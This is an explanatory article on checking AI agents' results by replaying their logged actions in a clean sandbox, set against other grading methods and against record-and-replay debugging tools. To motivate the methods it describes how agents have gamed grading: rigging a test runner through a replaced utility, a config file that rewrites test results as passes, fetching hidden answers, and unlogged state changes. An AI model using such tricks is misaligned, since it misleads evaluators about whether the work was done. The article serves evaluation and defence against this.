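# Replaying an AI agent's recorded actions in a clean environment to verify the result

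## What a replay checks and how it differs from other ways of grading

In a replay, an evaluator checks an AI agent's work by running its recorded actions again, in order, on a fresh copy of the environment the agent started from, then grading the resulting state. The agent's success should recur if those actions produced it, but not if it came from something else, such as an unrecorded change.

An agent here means a language model plus the software that lets it act, which is usually called a harness, as in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The model acts by calling tools, which are functions with a name and arguments that do things like run a shell command, edit a file or look up an order. The harness gives the model a task, then carries out each tool call and returns the result. A run can be long. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating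 Agent Failures*, counted an average of 61 steps for an agent fixing bugs in open-source software.

The agent's tools run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent away from systems it shouldn't access. The sandbox is often a container, which starts from a saved image. The image matters for replay because anyone who has it can start a second, untouched copy of the sandbox (a clean environment).

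The action log is the ordered record of what the agent did: each command, tool call, click or keystroke, with its arguments. A framework that runs outside the sandbox can write this log where the agent's commands cannot reach it. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in at the model's request, according to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. But such a log records what was sent into the sandbox, not everything that happened inside it. A command that starts a script is one entry, no matter what the script does over the next hour. Logging code can also have bugs. UK AISI had to fix one in Inspect that let agent commands bypass the recording.

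The last part is the grader, the program that decides whether the agent did the task. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight. The grader should ignore that claim and look for a reservation in the database. Many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing agents) work this way. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) lists four well-known ones that grade the state left at the end of the run.

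### A grader inside the agent's own sandbox

Grading the state catches agents that only claim to have succeeded, but the agent controlled that state for the whole run. A grader usually has to run code to find out whether it works, and the obvious place to run it is the sandbox that already contains it. In Inspect, graders run commands and read files through the same interface as the agent's tools, according to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*. The grader's tests may therefore run among files, programs and background processes that the agent left behind.

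*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that replaces a download utility during a benchmark task. The test setup later calls that utility, which installs a modified test runner that reports success whether or not the agent solved the task. The grader's list of checks is unchanged, but the grader runs them on a machine the agent has tampered with.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying flaw "isolation failure", meaning that the agent and grader share an environment, so any change the agent makes can corrupt the grading. Their automated auditing tool reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task, though some of its attacks used other flaws, such as answers left within reach. The scores show how vulnerable the benchmarks were to a tool built to attack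 them, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary agents cheat.

A result can fail to reproduce even when the agent hasn't cheated. *HerAgent* (2026) describes an agent that installs and configures software projects, trying commands until the project runs. The agent may set a temporary variable, leave a package in a cache or manually run a command that it leaves out of the final setup script. The project then works in that sandbox but may not work elsewhere.

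### Three ways to grade

The simplest approach is to inspect the live state by running the checks in the sandbox exactly as the agent left it. No state is lost, so if the task was to set up a web server, the server is still running and the grader can send it a request. However, the evaluator has to trust everything the agent could have altered.

Artifact re-execution moves only the agent's product (a patch, a script, a set of files) into a clean environment and runs it there. Houlamy and colleagues built a grading system on this principle. It finds the files that differ from the original image in the directories meant to hold the agent's work, and copies them onto a fresh copy of the image. The replaced download utility lies outside those directories, so it isn't copied into the environment where the tests run. When the team compared its system with the original graders, it had to leave out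 five tasks because their tests checked for things that copying the files also leaves behind: a server the agent had left running, software installed elsewhere, or a file's permission settings.

The evaluator still has to trust the product once it runs. Wang and colleagues show that a patch can contain a nine-line configuration file that the test program loads automatically and that rewrites every test result as a pass. A fresh container would load that file too. Artifact re-execution also discards the history of the product, so it can miss problems that only the history shows. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that was supposed to match up telecom records but instead downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository. Its file was correct, and an isolated grader gave it full marks.

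To replay an agent's work, Shen and colleagues start a fresh container from the task's image and run the recorded commands in order, each with its recorded time limit. After every step they compare the new output with the recorded output. They also compare a state fingerprint, a compact summary that in this procedure includes the list of changed files. Rerunning the commands restarts any servers they started and restores the software they installed and the permissions they set. It does not reproduce unlogged changes, meaning changes to the live state that no log entry accounts for. The evaluator has to trust that the log is complete, that the fresh copy matches the original starting point, and that the environment responds the same way twice.

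Replay is not always stricter than the other methods, as the download utility shows. If the agent replaced the utility with an ordinary logged command, a replay replaces it again, and a grader that runs its tests in the replayed environment calls the rigged version. Copying only the product would have removed this tampering.

| | Live-state inspection | Artifact re-execution | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
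| What the grader examines | The agent's own sandbox | A fresh copy plus the agent's product | A fresh copy plus the effects of every logged action |
| What the evaluator must trust | Everything the agent could alter | The product, once it runs | The log, the starting copy and the environment's consistency |
| What drops out | Nothing | The steps, running processes and anything outside the product | Changes that no log entry accounts for |
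| A download utility replaced by a logged command | Still rigged | Gone | Rigged again |

The word "replay" has several meanings in this area. Houlamy and colleagues use it for their copying of files. The final replay in *HerAgent* reruns the finished setup script in a clean container, which is also artifact re-execution. It skips any command the agent tried by hand but never wrote into the script, whereas a replay of the whole log would run that command again. In Apache SkyWalking's *Replay Claude Code Sessions Without Plugins or Configuration Changes* (2026), the word means browsing a recorded session on a timeline, without executing anything. *AJ-Bench* (2026) is closer to the sense used here, since it runs the recorded actions to rebuild an environment that an AI judge can then explore.

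### The model stays out of it

A language model generates text by sampling, which is partly random, so the same agent may take a different route each time it attempts the same task. A replay avoids this randomness because it carries out the actions recorded in the log without calling the model. Only the environment has to behave the same way again. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) describes a tool that rebuilds the starting state, executes the recorded actions without model calls, and checks file hashes (short digests that change when a file changes) before and after each action.

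The environment can still be nondeterministic, meaning the same action from the same visible state can give different results. Common causes are clocks, random numbers and network responses, but timing alone is enough. The test setup in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) executes a fixed list of tool calls against a small local service that waits up to a quarter of a second before applying a write. Whether the write counts towards the score depends on when the grader checks the service.

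A replay checks where one particular result came from, whereas running the agent again measures how reliable the agent is. People often rerun an agent when they doubt a result, but the new run reveals little about the original one. Shen and colleagues ran an agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. It succeeded every time on 77, never on 28, and only sometimes on the other 45. Suppose an agent honestly solves one of those 45 tasks, and its success rate there is one half. A second run would fail half the time, so a failure is almost no evidence about the first result. A second success doesn't settle much either, because an agent that found a shortcut once may find it again.

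In *reproducible agent trajectory*, Monperrus sets a very strict standard for replay. File edits, replayed from the version of the code that preceded the session, must give exactly the committed files, and every shell command must print byte-identical output. A grader can usually accept less, because a command that prints the current time fails this test without affecting whether the task got done. But Monperrus seems right that when a command fails, the run depended on something the log doesn't contain. That could be an installed package or a random seed, so a failed command is far from enough to accuse the agent of cheating.

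### A shop refund, live and replayed

Take an agent that handles support for an online shop. A customer writes in about a lamp that arrived broken. The agent works on the shop's database only through tools, an arrangement borrowed from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents. At the end of the live run (the original one, with the model making the choices) the log contains four calls:

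1. Look up order 5017. The result is one lamp, $40, delivered.
2. Check the policy on damaged goods. The result is a full refund.
3. Issue a refund of $40 on order 5017.
4. Send the customer a message confirming the refund.

During the live run, another database write added $50 to the customer's store credit, but the log has no entry for it. The evaluator restores the database to its starting state on a separate machine and reruns the four calls, using a dummy mailbox so that the customer doesn't get a second message.

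| Database entry | Before | After the live run | After the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 5017 | Delivered | Refunded | Refunded |
| Refunds to the customer's card | None | $40 | $40 |
| Messages to the customer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Customer's store credit | $10 | **$60** | $10 |

A grader that checks only for the refund passes the live state. It also passes the replayed state, because the refund was a logged action and the replay repeated it. An evaluator who looks only at the two grades will therefore miss the $50. To find it, the evaluator has to compare the two end states, row by row or by fingerprint.

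τ-bench uses a stricter rule, under which an agent handling a return passes only if that return is the only write to the database. If the same rule is applied to the refund, the live state fails and the replayed state passes, because the customer's $50 of unexplained credit appears only in the live state. Someone who graded only the replay would approve the agent and miss the extra credit. I would not call that a defect of replay, exactly, but it is a reason to keep the live state.

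Replay is useful when the unlogged change is the one the task required. If the shop had asked for $50 of store credit as an apology, the live state would pass and the replayed state would fail, because none of the four calls adds credit.

Even then, the table doesn't show who made the unlogged write. The agent may have reached the database by a route the harness failed to log, a scheduled loyalty bonus may have fallen due, or another session may have been using the same database. Runs do affect each other in practice. Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

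The replay itself may also produce an error. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, has a replay feature whose documentation warns that results can be unexpected or wrong if any action is nondeterministic or if the starting state differs from that of the original run.

Suppose someone made the "clean" copy of the shop's database an hour late, after the refund had gone through. The third call now returns an error because the order has already been refunded. In a live run, the model would have read that error and might have changed course, but the replay runs without a model, so it proceeds to the fourth call and confirms a refund that has just failed. The OpenHands feature ignores the recorded results of actions, so it can't detect the problem by comparing them with the new results. Shen and colleagues guard against this by stopping the replay and discarding the run at the first divergence,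 the point where the replay's output or state differs from the original.

For the nondeterministic case, suppose the shop's refund tool randomly issues a $50 goodwill bonus on some refunds. The live run included the bonus and the replay didn't. The table looks exactly the same, even though the log is complete and the agent did nothing wrong.

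## The conditions under which a replay proves the result

In the refund example, we assumed that the same actions, run from the same starting point, lead to the same result unless something unlogged interferes. A short proof shows what conditions this assumption requires.

Let s(t) be the state of the environment just before the agent's action number t. For work in a terminal, *SWE-Residual* (2026), which tests how well agents continue from another agent's earlier work, counts files, installed packages, configuration and running processes as part of the state. Let a(t) be the action, and let e(t) be whatever reaches the environment from outside while the action runs, such as a clock reading or a network response. The next state is then

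s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t), e(t))

where T stands for everything the environment does with the action. Programs that use random numbers seem to break this, because the same action can then lead to different states. But Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, a paper on planning under uncertainty, show how to turn a random environment into an equivalent deterministic one by treating the random numbers as part of the state. Here it is handier to count them as part of e(t).

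Now write r(t) for the state of the replay, and suppose that four conditions hold:

- The replay starts from the same state, so r(0) = s(0).
- The log holds every action that changed the state, in the order in which the actions took effect.
- T is deterministic, so the same state, action and input always give the same next state.
- The replay receives the same input e(t) at every step.

The proof is by induction. The two runs agree at step 0. If they agree at step t, the replay applies the same action to the same state with the same input. Because T is deterministic, the next state is also the same, so the runs agree at step t+1. They therefore agree at every step, including the last. Engineers have long used this argument to keep backup servers identical. In *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, Schneider (1990) starts copies of a service in the same state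 and gives them the same requests in the same order, so they all produce the same output.

If the log is incomplete, the replay still reaches the state that the logged actions produce on their own, but the live state may also include the effects of unlogged changes. If the two end states differ and the other conditions hold, an unlogged change must have caused the difference. A replay therefore tests whether the log is complete, and the evaluator has to ensure the other conditions in some other way.

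Matching end states don't prove that the log is complete. A later action may have overwritten an unlogged change. An unlogged event can also affect which actions the agent takes, and the replay then repeats those actions. Suppose an agent reads the hidden answers in a way the log misses, then types the right answer with an ordinary logged command. The replay types the same answer, and the end states match exactly.

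Evaluators also rarely compare whole states. Shen and colleagues use 26 rules to mask values such as timestamps, temporary paths and memory addresses before they compare outputs. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a model carry out a task again, then compares the end states after removing volatile details that don't matter to the task. This masking prevents many false alarms, but a match then shows agreement only in the part of the state that the evaluator compared.

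### What goes wrong when a condition fails

Two starting states that look identical can still differ. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, used a benchmark whose tools can fail at random. They saved 24 intermediate states, restored copies of each, and continued from the copies with a fixed script instead of a model. The copies had identical hashes and the same random seed, and they always agreed with one another. But they diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

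The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers. Suppose the seed produces 8, 3, 5, 1, and the live run has already used the 8 and the 3. Its next number is 5, but a restored copy restarts the stream and gets 8. Every copy restarts the same way, so comparing copies with each other will never reveal the error. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position as well, all 24 states matched the live run. Replaying the recorded actions from the beginning also reproduced all 24 states, because those actions use up the same random numbers.

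A gap in the log can make later actions fail in the replay. If the agent created a folder and the log has no entry for it, a later command that copies a file into the folder will fail. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, saved records that lacked some of the model's tool calls on 19 of 28 runs. SWE-agent refuses a reply that contains several calls, or a call with an invalid argument, and it records neither the reply nor the refusal. These gaps wouldn't affect a replay, since the refused calls never ran. But the records looked complete, and a reader couldn't tell if a call that did run were missing.

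Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps only because their sandbox kept a second record outside the harness. They also made a different harness write false records on 28 runs and protected each record with a hash chain, a common basis for tamper-evident logs. The chain passed verification on all 28 runs because it detects only changes made after the harness has written an entry.

Order matters most obviously when two actions write to the same place. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026) gives an example in which two processes respond to the same event, and one sets a value to 1 while the other sets it to 2. Whichever writes last decides the result. Swapping two actions can also change the result when they don't write to the same place, as another of Nakajima's examples shows. Two processes each send a signal. A third wakes up on the first signal, checks whether the second has arrived,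 and writes 0 or 1. The result depends on the order of the signals, even though only one process writes anything.

An agent that makes several tool calls at once can create the same problem. The log then needs to record the order in which the calls took effect, which may differ from the order in which the harness sent them. Under Schneider's test, reordering two requests is harmless if they give the same outputs and the same final state in either order. Leaving out a command that truly only reads doesn't affect the end state of the replay.

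Whether T is deterministic depends partly on where the evaluator draws the boundary of the environment. Suppose a script starts two workers that each add a line to the same file. The faster worker writes first, so the file can differ between two runs of the same command. At the level of shell commands, T is therefore nondeterministic. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues) replays an entire simulated computer with a single processor. It records timer interrupts and other outside events, along with the exact point in the execution at which each one arrives. Replaying each event at its recorded point reproduces the outcome of race conditions like this one.

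Schneider describes a similar repair for a program that repeatedly reads a sensor and adjusts a machine. If the program reads the sensor itself, the result depends on how fast its loop runs. The repair is to send each reading to the program as part of a request, so that the result depends only on the requests. In the notation used here, this moves the reading out of T and into the inputs.

The last condition fails whenever an outside service responds differently. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that requested data from Wikipedia and got a normal reply. When the run was repeated with the same action and no tampering, Wikipedia returned error 429, which means too many requests.

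### The four conditions in *Repair or Resample?*

Luan and colleagues published their own list of replay conditions in August 2026. They study teams of AI agents that fail at web tasks, and want to test a repair at one step without changing anything before it. Their system, SymTrace, restarts the agents' software, intercepts every model call and tool call before that step, and answers each one from the record. Everything runs live from that step onwards.

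| Condition in *Repair or Resample?* | Counterpart in the proof above |
|---|---|
| The task, setup, code and configuration stay fixed | Same starting state and same T |
| The agents' software behaves deterministically, given the same state, input and result | Deterministic T |
| The record captures every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state | Complete and ordered log, same inputs |
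| The replay returns a recorded result only after checking the call's position and content, and it checks each replayed step against a hash | None |

The proof has no counterpart to the last condition because it assumes that the right input arrives at each step. In practice a replay may go wrong, and the check stops it at the first mismatch, before an agent can receive an answer meant for a different call. Checking the position matters because an agent may make the same call twice, such as listing a folder before and after adding a file. The runtime described in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each tool response under the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. Both are the same for the two listings, so that key alone can't show which response belongs to which call.

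The two lists differ more because SymTrace rebuilds what the agents experienced and leaves the environment alone. It needs the recorded model responses because it runs the agents' software again, whereas a replay of an action log already has the actions. It answers tool calls from the record, so the tools don't run. Luan and colleagues point out that returning a stored "success" message for a write does not recreate the object. In the shop example, all four of their conditions could hold and the agent could receive the message that the refund went through, while the restored database contained no refund. They therefore add that any outside state the later steps depend on must be reset, isolated or restored. This is the main requirement for an evaluator who wants to grade the final state.

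The SymTrace results also show that replaying the early steps exactly does not guarantee the same outcome. In replays of 536 failed runs, every replayed step matched its recorded hash, but only 81% of the replays reproduced the original failure, compared with 68% when the researchers reran the whole task. Part of the reason is that SymTrace reused only two or three steps in 381 of the 536 cases. The remaining steps ran live, including the request that Wikipedia refused.

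### Supplying an input or computing it again

Suppose an agent trains a model and runs a test program, which prints an accuracy of 0.97. A later command copies that number into a results file. If an evaluator supplies the recorded output during the replay, the replay is deterministic, but the results file will contain 0.97 even if the agent secretly altered the test program. If the evaluator instead runs the test program again in the clean environment, the replay won't include any unlogged alteration, and the program will print the true accuracy. But training may involve randomness, so an honest agent's 0.97 might come out as 0.96.

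Existing tools differ in how much they execute again. *NovaFabric* (2026) has a mode that runs the recorded command again but reuses the recorded model responses and the recorded results of tools connected through a common protocol called MCP. This suits a developer who wants to see the same run again. *ControlScope* (2026) executes the recorded calls again in an isolated workspace, then compares the new outputs and final files with the recorded ones, after adjusting for differences in file times. The second approach gives much stronger evidence that the actions produced the result.

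The replay should recompute any value that the clean environment can work out from its own state, such as a file listing, a test result or the result of a query to a database inside the sandbox. Haeberlen and colleagues don't record what their simulated computer reads from its disk, because the auditor has a trusted copy of the disk and can reconstruct the same data. The replay has to take outside inputs, such as the time of day, a web page or a customer's message, from a record, because no computation inside the sandbox could recover them.

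The line between what is replayed from a recording and what is run again has to be consistent. *R2*, by Guo, Wang and colleagues, describes a debugging tool that records the results of functions chosen by the developer and returns them during the replay. In its example, two functions, f1 and f2, both call f3 to communicate with the outside. If the developer records only f1, then during the replay f1 gets the old answers while f2 contacts the outside again, and the two can receive conflicting information. An agent could receive conflicting information in the same way if the evaluator recorded the pages opened in its browser but let its shell commands download them again.

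Guo and colleagues also warn against taking some operations on a piece of state from the recording while executing others for real. If the replay returns a recorded "connection opened" without opening a connection, a real attempt to read from that connection will fail. Likewise, if an evaluator supplies the recorded reply to "start the server" without starting it, the next command can't run against that server.

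Their rules require recording every source of nondeterminism so that the replay is faithful, but an evaluator wants to recompute everything the agent could have tampered with. These aims conflict when a program runs in the sandbox and depends on thread timing, because it is both nondeterministic and open to tampering. The evaluator can either control the timing or accept that some honest runs will diverge.

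An agent may influence even a genuine outside input. It could upload a file to a public website and download it later, so that the recorded response is genuine but the agent wrote its contents. It could also redirect a web address to a server it has started inside the sandbox, so that the "web page" never came from outside. Haeberlen and colleagues, who study cheating in online games, note that a player's machine can record false information and still produce a replay that looks correct. In their system, other players' messages are hard to forge because the players sign them, but a cheater could still invent mouse movements that aim a weapon perfectly.

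For an agent, it helps to record network traffic outside the sandbox, where the agent can't alter the recording, and to note where each response came from. That deals with the redirected address but not with the uploaded file. If the agent can write to an outside service, it's safer to treat the service as part of the state and give the replay its own fresh copy. This also avoids repeating real actions. Nakajima separates whether a replay can reuse a call's recorded result from what the call did to the world. For example, a stored receipt lets the replay continue after an email, but the original email was still sent.

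### What the two grades can mean

Evaluators often record only whether the live state passed and whether the replayed state passed. Each of the four combinations of these results has several explanations.

| Live grade | Replay grade | Explanations without cheating | Explanations with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The logged actions did the task, or the grader is too lenient | Logged tampering that the replay repeats, a stolen answer entered with a logged command, or a forged input |
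| Pass | Fail | A background job or another user did part of the work, the harness missed an action, the starting copy was wrong, or an input differed | An unlogged change made the task look done |
| Fail | Pass | An outage or delay affected only the live run, or an unlogged event spoiled good work | An unlogged change broke a rule that the logged actions obeyed |
| Fail | Fail | The logged actions didn't do the task, the grader is broken, or the two runs failed for different reasons | An attempt to cheat didn't work |

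When both grades are passes, the logged actions are enough to satisfy the grader, but they may not have been honest. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) scores each run separately for correctness and integrity, because a run can be correct and still exploit a flaw in the task. In a milder case, one of the agent teams that Luan and colleagues studied had to find how often it snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. It couldn't get the weather records, so it answered 30% based on general historical patterns, and the grader accepted the answer. The team admitted what it had done, so this was hardly cheating, but a replay that submitted the same answer would pass without any of the required evidence.

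A replay may also have gone wrong even if both runs pass, and comparing only their grades would not reveal it. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, the final grade never differed between the live run and a restored copy, even at the setting where 20 of the 24 states diverged. Their script retried tools that failed, so both runs reached the same grade through different steps.

A live pass followed by a failed replay suggests cheating, but how strongly depends on how often honest runs also fail to replay. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 runs pass, and 10 of them relied on an unlogged cheat that the replay removes. If 5% of the 990 honest runs also fail in the replay, there are about 50 false alarms, and only about one failure in six is a cheat. If just 0.5% of the honest runs fail, there are about five false alarms, and about two failures in three are cheats. The same failed replay can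 therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence, depending on the environment.

If two replays of a run disagree with each other, something in the environment is nondeterministic or an input is missing. If they agree with each other but not with the live run, the evaluator can't conclude that the agent cheated, because an input may still be missing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's copies behaved this way when only the position in the random stream was missing.

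Runs that fail live but pass in the replay are easy to overlook, because few people replay failures. An agent has little reason to cheat in order to fail, so a large number of these runs suggests that the environment is unstable. The number is only a rough gauge, because a random disturbance is probably more likely to break a working solution than to fix a broken one.

A more direct approach is to run a fixed, honest script in the live environment, replay it, and count how often the replay differs from the live run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend a similar check for research on why agents fail, in which researchers measure how often a restored run matches an unaltered live one and publish that rate with any conclusion that depends on the replay.

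## Record and replay in debugging and software testing

Programmers struggled with unrepeatable runs long before AI agents existed. They commonly look for a bug by running the program repeatedly with the same input, examining a different point each time, until they find the faulty line. This works only if the program does the same thing every time, and a program made of several cooperating processes often doesn't. *Execution replay and debugging* (Ronsse, De Bosschere and Chassin de Kergommeaux, 2000) describes how a debugger can even make a bug vanish by changing the timing of the processes. Programmers call these bugs Heisenbugs.

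Record-and-replay debugging records one run of a program and uses the recording to steer later runs, so that the bug appears every time. Some tools can now reproduce a run down to the single instruction, but they do so by feeding recorded values back into the program, which limits their use for checking an agent's result. Software testers use cruder recorders that repeat only a user's clicks and touches, while the app computes everything else afresh. This is much closer to replaying an agent's actions, but these replays often fail.

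### Sources of nondeterminism inside a machine

A processor is mostly deterministic, so the differences between two runs of a program come mainly from the program's environment. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls files, the network and devices. A program reads a file or opens a connection by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel can also interrupt a program with a signal, for example when a timer runs out. A program may have several threads, which are strands of execution that share memory.

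The table lists the main sources of nondeterminism and how rr, a debugging recorder for Linux, handles each one, according to *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017).

| Source | What can vary | How rr deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| System calls | The data that the kernel returns | Saves the registers and memory that each call changed, then restores those values in the replay |
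| Clock reads | The time, which a program can also read without a system call | Intercepts the processor's clock instruction, and turns the other shortcuts into real system calls |
| Signals | The instruction at which the signal arrives | Measures the program's progress and delivers the signal at the same point |
| Thread scheduling | The order in which threads use shared memory | Runs one thread at a time and records each switch |
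| Memory layout | The addresses at which Linux places the program and its data | Recreates the recorded layout |
| Random-number instruction | The number that the processor produces | Patches the one library in which the developers found the instruction |
| Processor core | The core's number, which affects some library code | Keeps all threads on one fixed core in both runs |

A recorder can save the values a program read, or only the order in which events happened. If two threads share a counter, for example, the recorder can save every value each thread read from it, or save only which thread used it first and let the replay recompute the values. Ronsse and colleagues report that an early tool that saved every value was impractical because it produced a megabyte of data per second on an old VAX minicomputer. Saving the order takes far less time and space, but recorders still have to save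 outside inputs, such as the time of day, as values.

Ronsse and colleagues explain that a recorder faithfully reproduces events above the level at which it records but leaves those below it unknown. An agent's action log records at a very high level, so it couldn't determine the order of the two workers in the earlier script. Recording at a lower level adds more overhead and disturbs the live run more.

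### How rr records and replays a program

Mozilla started rr to help its developers debug the Firefox browser. It works on unmodified programs and an ordinary Linux kernel. It draws a boundary around a group of processes and their memory, with the kernel on the outside, and records whatever crosses that boundary. If rr captures all of it, the processor will repeat the same computation inside the boundary during replay.

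Suppose a program reads 100 bytes from a file while rr is recording:

1. The program makes the system call. The kernel pauses the thread and notifies rr.
2. rr lets the call go ahead, and the kernel fetches the 100 bytes.
3. The kernel pauses the thread again at the end of the call. rr saves the bytes and the processor's registers, then lets the program continue.

During the replay, rr places a breakpoint at the system-call instruction. When the program reaches it, rr skips the instruction and restores the saved bytes and register values, so the kernel never executes the call. This requires a model of which parts of memory each system call can change. rr's developers wrote one that covers most Linux system calls, and they have to keep extending it.

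If threads ran on several cores at once, the order in which they accessed shared memory could change from run to run. rr avoids this by running one thread at a time. It interrupts the running thread now and then to let the others run, and records when each switch happens. A switch at the wrong moment can still trigger a race bug in the program, and the replay will then reproduce it.

Signals are harder, because rr has to deliver each one at exactly the same point in the replay, perhaps in the middle of a loop that runs a million times. Processors have counters for completed instructions, but O'Callahan and colleagues found them too unreliable. For example, an instruction that needs a page of memory the kernel hasn't loaded yet restarts, and the processor counts it twice. Modern Intel processors had only one suitable counter, for completed conditional branches (the points where a program either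 jumps or carries on). rr saves this count along with the register contents.

The counter also triggers its interrupt late, often by dozens of instructions. To replay a signal that arrived after 5,000 branches, rr schedules an interrupt somewhat earlier, then sets a breakpoint at the recorded instruction. The program may hit the breakpoint many times, and rr delivers the signal only when both the branch count and the registers match the recording.

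Pausing the program at every system call made early versions slow, so the developers added a small library that records common calls from inside the program. They also let the file system share large blocks of data with the recording instead of copying them. With these two changes, recording a large file copy took about 1.5 times as long as the copy itself, down from about 25 times.

O'Callahan and colleagues measured five workloads on a laptop with four cores. The figures below are multiples of the normal running time.

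| Workload | Recording | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a directory of source code | 1.49 | 0.72 |
| Compiling a program with eight parallel jobs | 7.85 | 11.93 |
| A JavaScript benchmark | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| Firefox's tests of web forms | 1.49 | 1.01 |
| A network test of the Samba file server | 1.57 | 1.23 |

Compiling is slow partly because rr forces eight jobs onto one core, which alone multiplies the time by 3.36. The compilation also starts 2,430 processes, most of them short, and each makes at least 80 system calls before the fast library loads. A coding agent spends much of its time compiling and running tests, so this row is probably a better guide to its recording overhead than the others. The compilation also produced about 16 MB of compressed recording per second of normal running time, or 57 GB per hour, whereas the JavaScript benchmark would produce less than 0.3 GB per hour.

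Replay can be faster than the original run because it skips the time a program spends waiting. That should help with agents, since a sandbox often sits idle while the model generates the next action.

In 2017, rr had several limits that matter for agents. It didn't work on ARM processors or with most cloud providers, which didn't give virtual machines access to the counter rr needs. It offered little support for moving a recording to another machine. It also blocked direct access to the graphics processor, because the graphics driver can change shared memory outside rr's control, which is awkward when the agent's task is to train a model. Recording can also change the run, because rr makes all the threads share one core and some bugs never appear under that condition. The developers added a mode that randomises the scheduling to expose more of them.

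O'Callahan and colleagues assume that the programs rr records have bugs but aren't malicious. To communicate with a sandboxed process, rr opens a small hole in the sandbox, and a hostile program that knew about the hole could escape through it. An evaluator who suspects an agent of tampering therefore shouldn't run rr within the agent's reach.

### Recording the whole machine

A recorder can instead record a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. O'Callahan and colleagues cite ReVirt (2002) as an early example. ReVirt was designed to analyse break-ins, so its recorder ran underneath the virtual machine, where an intruder who took over the operating system couldn't easily switch it off. It saved outside inputs and the exact point in execution where each interrupt occurred. Logging added at most 8% to the running time in tests, and the log for a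 day of ordinary desktop use took up 0.2 GB.

QEMU, an open-source emulator for many kinds of computer, has a similar replay mode. According to QEMU's *Record/replay*, the recording contains keyboard and mouse input, network packets, audio and serial-port input, and hardware clock readings. It leaves out reads from the machine's own disk and memory, which the replay recomputes, as in Haeberlen and colleagues' system. But rr has to save the result of every file read, because the file system lies outside its boundary.

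The recording also needs to include when each input arrived. In *Execution Record/Replay*, Dovgalyuk and Bennée (2022) explain that QEMU saves the number of instructions executed between one event and the next. The same count drives one of the machine's clocks, so QEMU doesn't need to record that clock. A program that waits for it to advance by a second will wait for the same number of instructions during recording and replay. QEMU still has to record random numbers from outside the machine and a clock that follows real time.

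Two of QEMU's design choices would suit an evaluator. QEMU can write all disk changes to a temporary layer, which leaves the original, clean image untouched. During a replay, it feeds the recorded packets to the virtual network card and disconnects the real network, so the replay can't send a customer a second message.

Recording adds little time to emulation, but emulation itself is slow. Dovgalyuk, Dmitriev and Makarov, in *Don’t Panic*, measured a recording overhead of 3% to 10% and a replay overhead of 130% to 190%. The recording grew by only 10 to 715 kilobits or kilobytes per second (their unit, "Kb", could mean either). Rittinghaus (2019) measured an average 30-fold slowdown for plain simulation in QEMU. At that rate, a one-minute task would take half an hour to simulate, and recording would add at most three minutes. ReVirt avoided most of this slowdown by running the virtual machine's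 instructions directly on the processor.

Moving the disk outside the boundary makes recording faster. *Deterministic replay specifics in case of minimal device set* reports a slowdown of 6% to 42% with this design, compared with 17% to 79% when the recorder covered the whole virtual machine. The recording is larger because it includes everything the machine read from its disk, but this also lets a developer replay it without the original disk image.

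### A perfect replay of a false result

A replay debugger has to reproduce whatever happened, including a corrupted result, so that the programmer can find the cause. An evaluator wants to know whether the agent's actions really lead to the result, and so must recompute it from trusted material. A more faithful recording can weaken this check, because replaying it may reproduce a corrupted result instead of recomputing the result.

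Suppose an agent secretly replaced a test program with one that always reports success, and the evaluator has an rr recording of the test. The recording includes the program files that the process loaded, so replaying it on a clean machine would still run the agent's version. The replay also skips the real file operations, so if the test wrote its score to a file, the clean machine would have no score file for a grader to inspect.

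With a whole-machine recording, the outcome depends on when the agent replaced the program. If the agent did so before the recording began, and the evaluator starts the replay from a trusted disk image, the machine will load the original program and the replay will diverge. The self-contained recording lacks this protection because it supplies the altered program from the saved disk data. If the agent replaced the program during the recording, the replay will repeat the replacement, even if a background process made the change and the action log has no entry for it. Because a whole-machine replay reproduces unlogged changes as well as logged ones, it can't show whether the action log is complete.

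That same faithfulness helps an evaluator trace an unlogged change after finding it. In the shop example, comparing the end states couldn't show who had raised the customer's store credit from $10 to $60. *FReD* (Arya, Denniston and colleagues, 2012) describes a debugger that can trace this kind of change. The programmer gives it a condition that was true at the start and false at the end, such as "the credit is $10". The debugger restores the program halfway through the run and tests the condition. If the condition still holds, the change came later, and otherwise it came earlier. The debugger keeps halving the interval until it reaches the statement responsible.

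Searching a run of 10<sup>15</sup> instructions, several days of work for one processor core, takes only about 50 tests. Arya and colleagues estimate that a search typically takes 1 to 100 minutes. The recording would have to include the process that changed the database, and if the value changed back and forth, the search would find only one of the changes.

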